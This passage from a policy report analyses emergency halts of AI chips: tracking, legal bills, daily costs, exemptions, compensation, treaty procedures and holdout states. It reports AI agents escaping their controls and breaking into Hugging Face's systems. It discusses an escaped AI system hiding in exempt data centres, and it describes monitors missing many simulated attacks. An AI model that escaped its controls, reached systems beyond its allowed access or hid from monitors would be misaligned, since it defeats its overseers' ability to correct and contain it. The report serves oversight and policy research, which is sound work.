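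Location tracking is further along. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions that a method that measures signal delays has been demonstrated on Nvidia H100s. In November, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relayed an MIT Technology Review interview with Representative Bill Foster. He said Nvidia staff had told him the company could implement the tracking proposed in the Chip Security Act, a US anti-smuggling bill. Nvidia's trade association had publicly called the same measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

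The Chip Security Act may soon become law as part of the annual defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) described this plan in July. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that once it is law, the commerce secretary would have up to a year to require security mechanisms on exported chips, and could choose periodic inspections over electronic tracking.

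The proposed Chip Security Act wouldn't create an off-switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that nothing in the bill shall be read as requiring a mechanism "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The fund presents this as a prohibition, but the quoted words only mean that the bill doesn't require one.

Even if every new chip needed a licence from tomorrow, the existing ones would remain. If computing power kept growing at its 2025 rate, those chips would make up only a ninth of the world's total within two years, but their number would not have fallen. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the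 total. Their draft treaty therefore requires states to find existing chips.

### What a halt costs per day

The price of the chips gives a rough lower estimate of the daily cost. Scher and colleagues put 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each. If owners write a chip off over five years, each idle day wastes $17 per chip. If they could have rented it out at $2 an hour, an assumed round figure, they lose $48 a day. The table applies both figures to the number of chips in use at the end of 2025, assuming all five leading labs spent half their computing power on research and training, as OpenAI did.

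| Halt | H100-equivalents idle | Cost per day at $17 | Cost per day at $48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training at the five labs | About 3 million | $52 million | $146 million |
| All use of AI chips | About 14 million | $240 million | $670 million |

A full shutdown thus costs nearly five times as much as a training stop, not counting the harm to users. These estimates are probably too low for late 2026 because companies have installed many more chips, though newer chips provide the same computing power for less money. If the installed stock has doubled and prices have held steady, a full shutdown would cost over $1.3 billion a day at the rental rate, more than three times airlines' daily losses at the height of the ash crisis.

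Users lose little in a training stop because they keep the models they already have, but in a full shutdown they lose those too. One study found that Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT lowered programmers' productivity by 6.4%, which gives a rough idea of the effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of 47 million professional software developers worldwide. If all of them lost 6.4% of their output, the loss would equal the work of three million people, or $600 million per working day at $200 of daily output per person.

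This figure covers only one occupation, and the tool that Italians lost in 2023 was far weaker than today's. But developers in some countries may use AI less than the Italians did. The figure also overlaps with the rental estimate, because part of what users gain from AI goes to pay for the chips, so the two shouldn't be added. Still, losses in software development alone could plausibly double the cost of a full shutdown, while adding almost nothing to the cost of a training stop.

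### Exemptions and compensation

Exempting hospitals, power grids and other essential users would make a halt less disruptive and remove the most sympathetic reasons for breaking it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes hardware that allows a narrower response than a complete chip shutdown by slowing AI work to varying degrees. A complete shutdown also stops unrelated work on the same system, and many threats don't require one.

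Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips should always allow a minimum of computing. This could include anything run on a small cluster with slow outside connections, as well as approved tasks such as running a model that the authorities have confirmed to be safe. They acknowledge that early versions of the hardware probably couldn't do this. MIRI's draft treaty would also let people keep using existing AI, and it allows safe applications such as self-driving cars.

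These exemptions work well for a stop to training, but in a shutdown aimed at an escaped system, the system could keep running in an exempt hospital data centre. Officials could disconnect exempt machines from outside networks and check them before leaving them on, but this takes time, and many hospitals rent their computing from large shared sites. Exemptions also lead to requests for more. In June 2026 selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before other customers, and in a longer halt, those left off such a list would ask why they were excluded.

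Safety research is the hardest exemption to define because it often involves training and running the same models that the halt is meant to restrict. A long pause that also stopped safety research would achieve little, since in Gan's model that research provides most of the benefit. In a two-week emergency, most safety research can wait, but the people trying to contain the dangerous system would need research on that system at once.

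Governments could compensate everyone else. Fourteen days at $670 million a day come to $9.4 billion, or about $19 billion if the installed stock has doubled. The US government could afford this. It gave airlines $5 billion in 2001, when the economy was much smaller. It would have to decide whether to pay the owners of the chips, the companies that rent them or the customers who lose a service.

Promising companies compensation before the emergency would lengthen a halt more than paying them afterwards without having promised to, because they would have less reason to lobby against the halt while the chips were off. They would also have less reason to help end it, and taxpayers would pay for every extra day. A government could pay in full for the announced term and less after that, but the pressure to end the halt would then return as soon as it overran. Money also doesn't make up for a lead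 lost to a rival that kept training, so compensation works best when all the close competitors have stopped.

### Who declares an emergency and who ends it

People will tolerate these costs for longer if they believe the danger is real. Inside a company, a few employees can quickly decide whether it is. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI changed its procedures after some of its AI agents escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A monitoring system now alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company can stop by default because each pause affects only a small part of its work.

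Governments would need stronger evidence to switch off a large share of the world's chips, and they would have to share it with rivals. In MIRI's draft, a party that suspects a violation asks the other side to explain, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. An executive council, initially the United States and China, can then order an inspection, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours.

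Scher and colleagues based this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation, so theirs is fast by diplomatic standards. But a government that waited for the full explanation would get inspectors on site on day six at the earliest, when nearly half of a two-week halt would be over. The council also decides on inspections by consensus, which seems to let the United States or China block an inspection of itself.

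Finke considers giving the decision to a council of experts, which could either estimate the overall risk of catastrophe or answer narrower questions that the governments had agreed on beforehand. Finke expects governments to resist letting a council judge the overall risk, because they weigh the dangers differently and would see it as a loss of sovereignty. An emergency does raise some narrower questions, such as whether the system is still running anywhere. But the best evidence would probably be in one company's logs, and a rival government might not trust experts who had seen only what that company chose to show them.

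A period without incidents would be a poor signal that the danger had passed. Finke cites a database with 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, or about 14 a fortnight, so officials would have to decide which were serious enough to count. Anyone who wanted the suspension to continue could cause an incident on purpose. An escaped system might also cause no incidents while it was hiding, and officials would then be unable to tell it from one that was gone.

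A false alarm would make the next halt harder to sustain, since operators who had lost money for nothing would restart sooner. In the earlier example of 20 independent operators, a two-week halt had a 57% chance of holding. If a false alarm doubled each operator's daily chance of defecting, that chance would fall to 33%, though the doubling is a guess. Officials could limit the damage by publishing their evidence and lifting the halt as soon as they found the mistake. A false alarm may also lead to better rules, as the excessive caution over volcanic ash eventually did.

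Trying too hard to avoid false alarms means missing more attacks, and monitoring already misses many. Axios reports that in ten trials of Anthropic's monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, 20 of the attacks were missed in all ten trials and only eight were caught in all ten. More sensitive monitors would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. The usual solution is to respond to weak evidence with small, brief stops and save large ones for strong evidence. That works within a company, but if Gruetzemacher is right that there is little between closing one data centre and closing whole regions, governments may have few intermediate options.

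### Countries outside the halt

Under MIRI's draft, members would try to prevent non-members from building dangerous AI mainly by refusing to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them. Members could also impose sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans. If a country still seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could take "Protective Actions", from sabotaging its computers to seizing or bombing its data centres. A member taking such action would have to say publicly what it was targeting and under what conditions it would stop. The executive council would review whether the action was necessary and proportionate.

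A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters in the meantime. Scher and colleagues mention several ways to make leaving even harder, including off-switches that the United States and China install in each other's data centres, but they do not include these in the main draft.

Most of these measures are too slow for a two-week emergency. Export controls don't affect chips that a country already has, and sanctions would take effect long after the halt was over. A 12-month notice period means no member could lawfully leave during the emergency, but it wouldn't physically stop one from restarting its chips. That leaves sabotage and force. Under the draft, these are a last resort, but members may skip the milder steps when time is short, as it would be in a two-week emergency. A false alarm could then lead to an attack on another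 country's data centres.

Whether holdouts matter depends on the purpose of the halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China both stopped, the next closest country would need perhaps two years to catch up, so governments could safely ignore every other country during a two-week halt to training. But if the aim were to shut down an escaped system, even a small country with one suitable data centre could matter. Offering to pay that country for its lost computing would be quicker than sanctions and much safer than an attack.

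Some critics believe that the leading countries themselves would never stop. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir, a PhD researcher at Deakin University, argues against what he considers the strongest form of the proposal, a conditional slowdown limited to the most advanced systems. He argues that each side would have to give up an advantage today without being able to confirm that its rival had done the same. Nuclear inspectors can visit an enrichment plant, he says, but the ingredients of AI are spread across the world economy.

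He prefers restraints that benefit each country whatever the others do, such as keeping humans in charge of lethal decisions and maintaining crisis lines between major powers.

Amir's argument is convincing for a pause of several years and weaker for an emergency stop. A rival that cheats for two weeks gains little in the race, and most of the chips are in few enough places for inspectors to visit. A government under attack from an uncontrolled AI system also has its own reasons to shut down the data centres on its territory that are running the system. In that respect the halt resembles the restraints he favours, but each country bears the losses from its own shutdown while all of them share the benefit, so each may wait for the others to go first. A crisis line would help, because governments could use it to agree on a time to switch off together. Scher and colleagues list hotlines between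 American and Chinese officials among the steps governments could take now.
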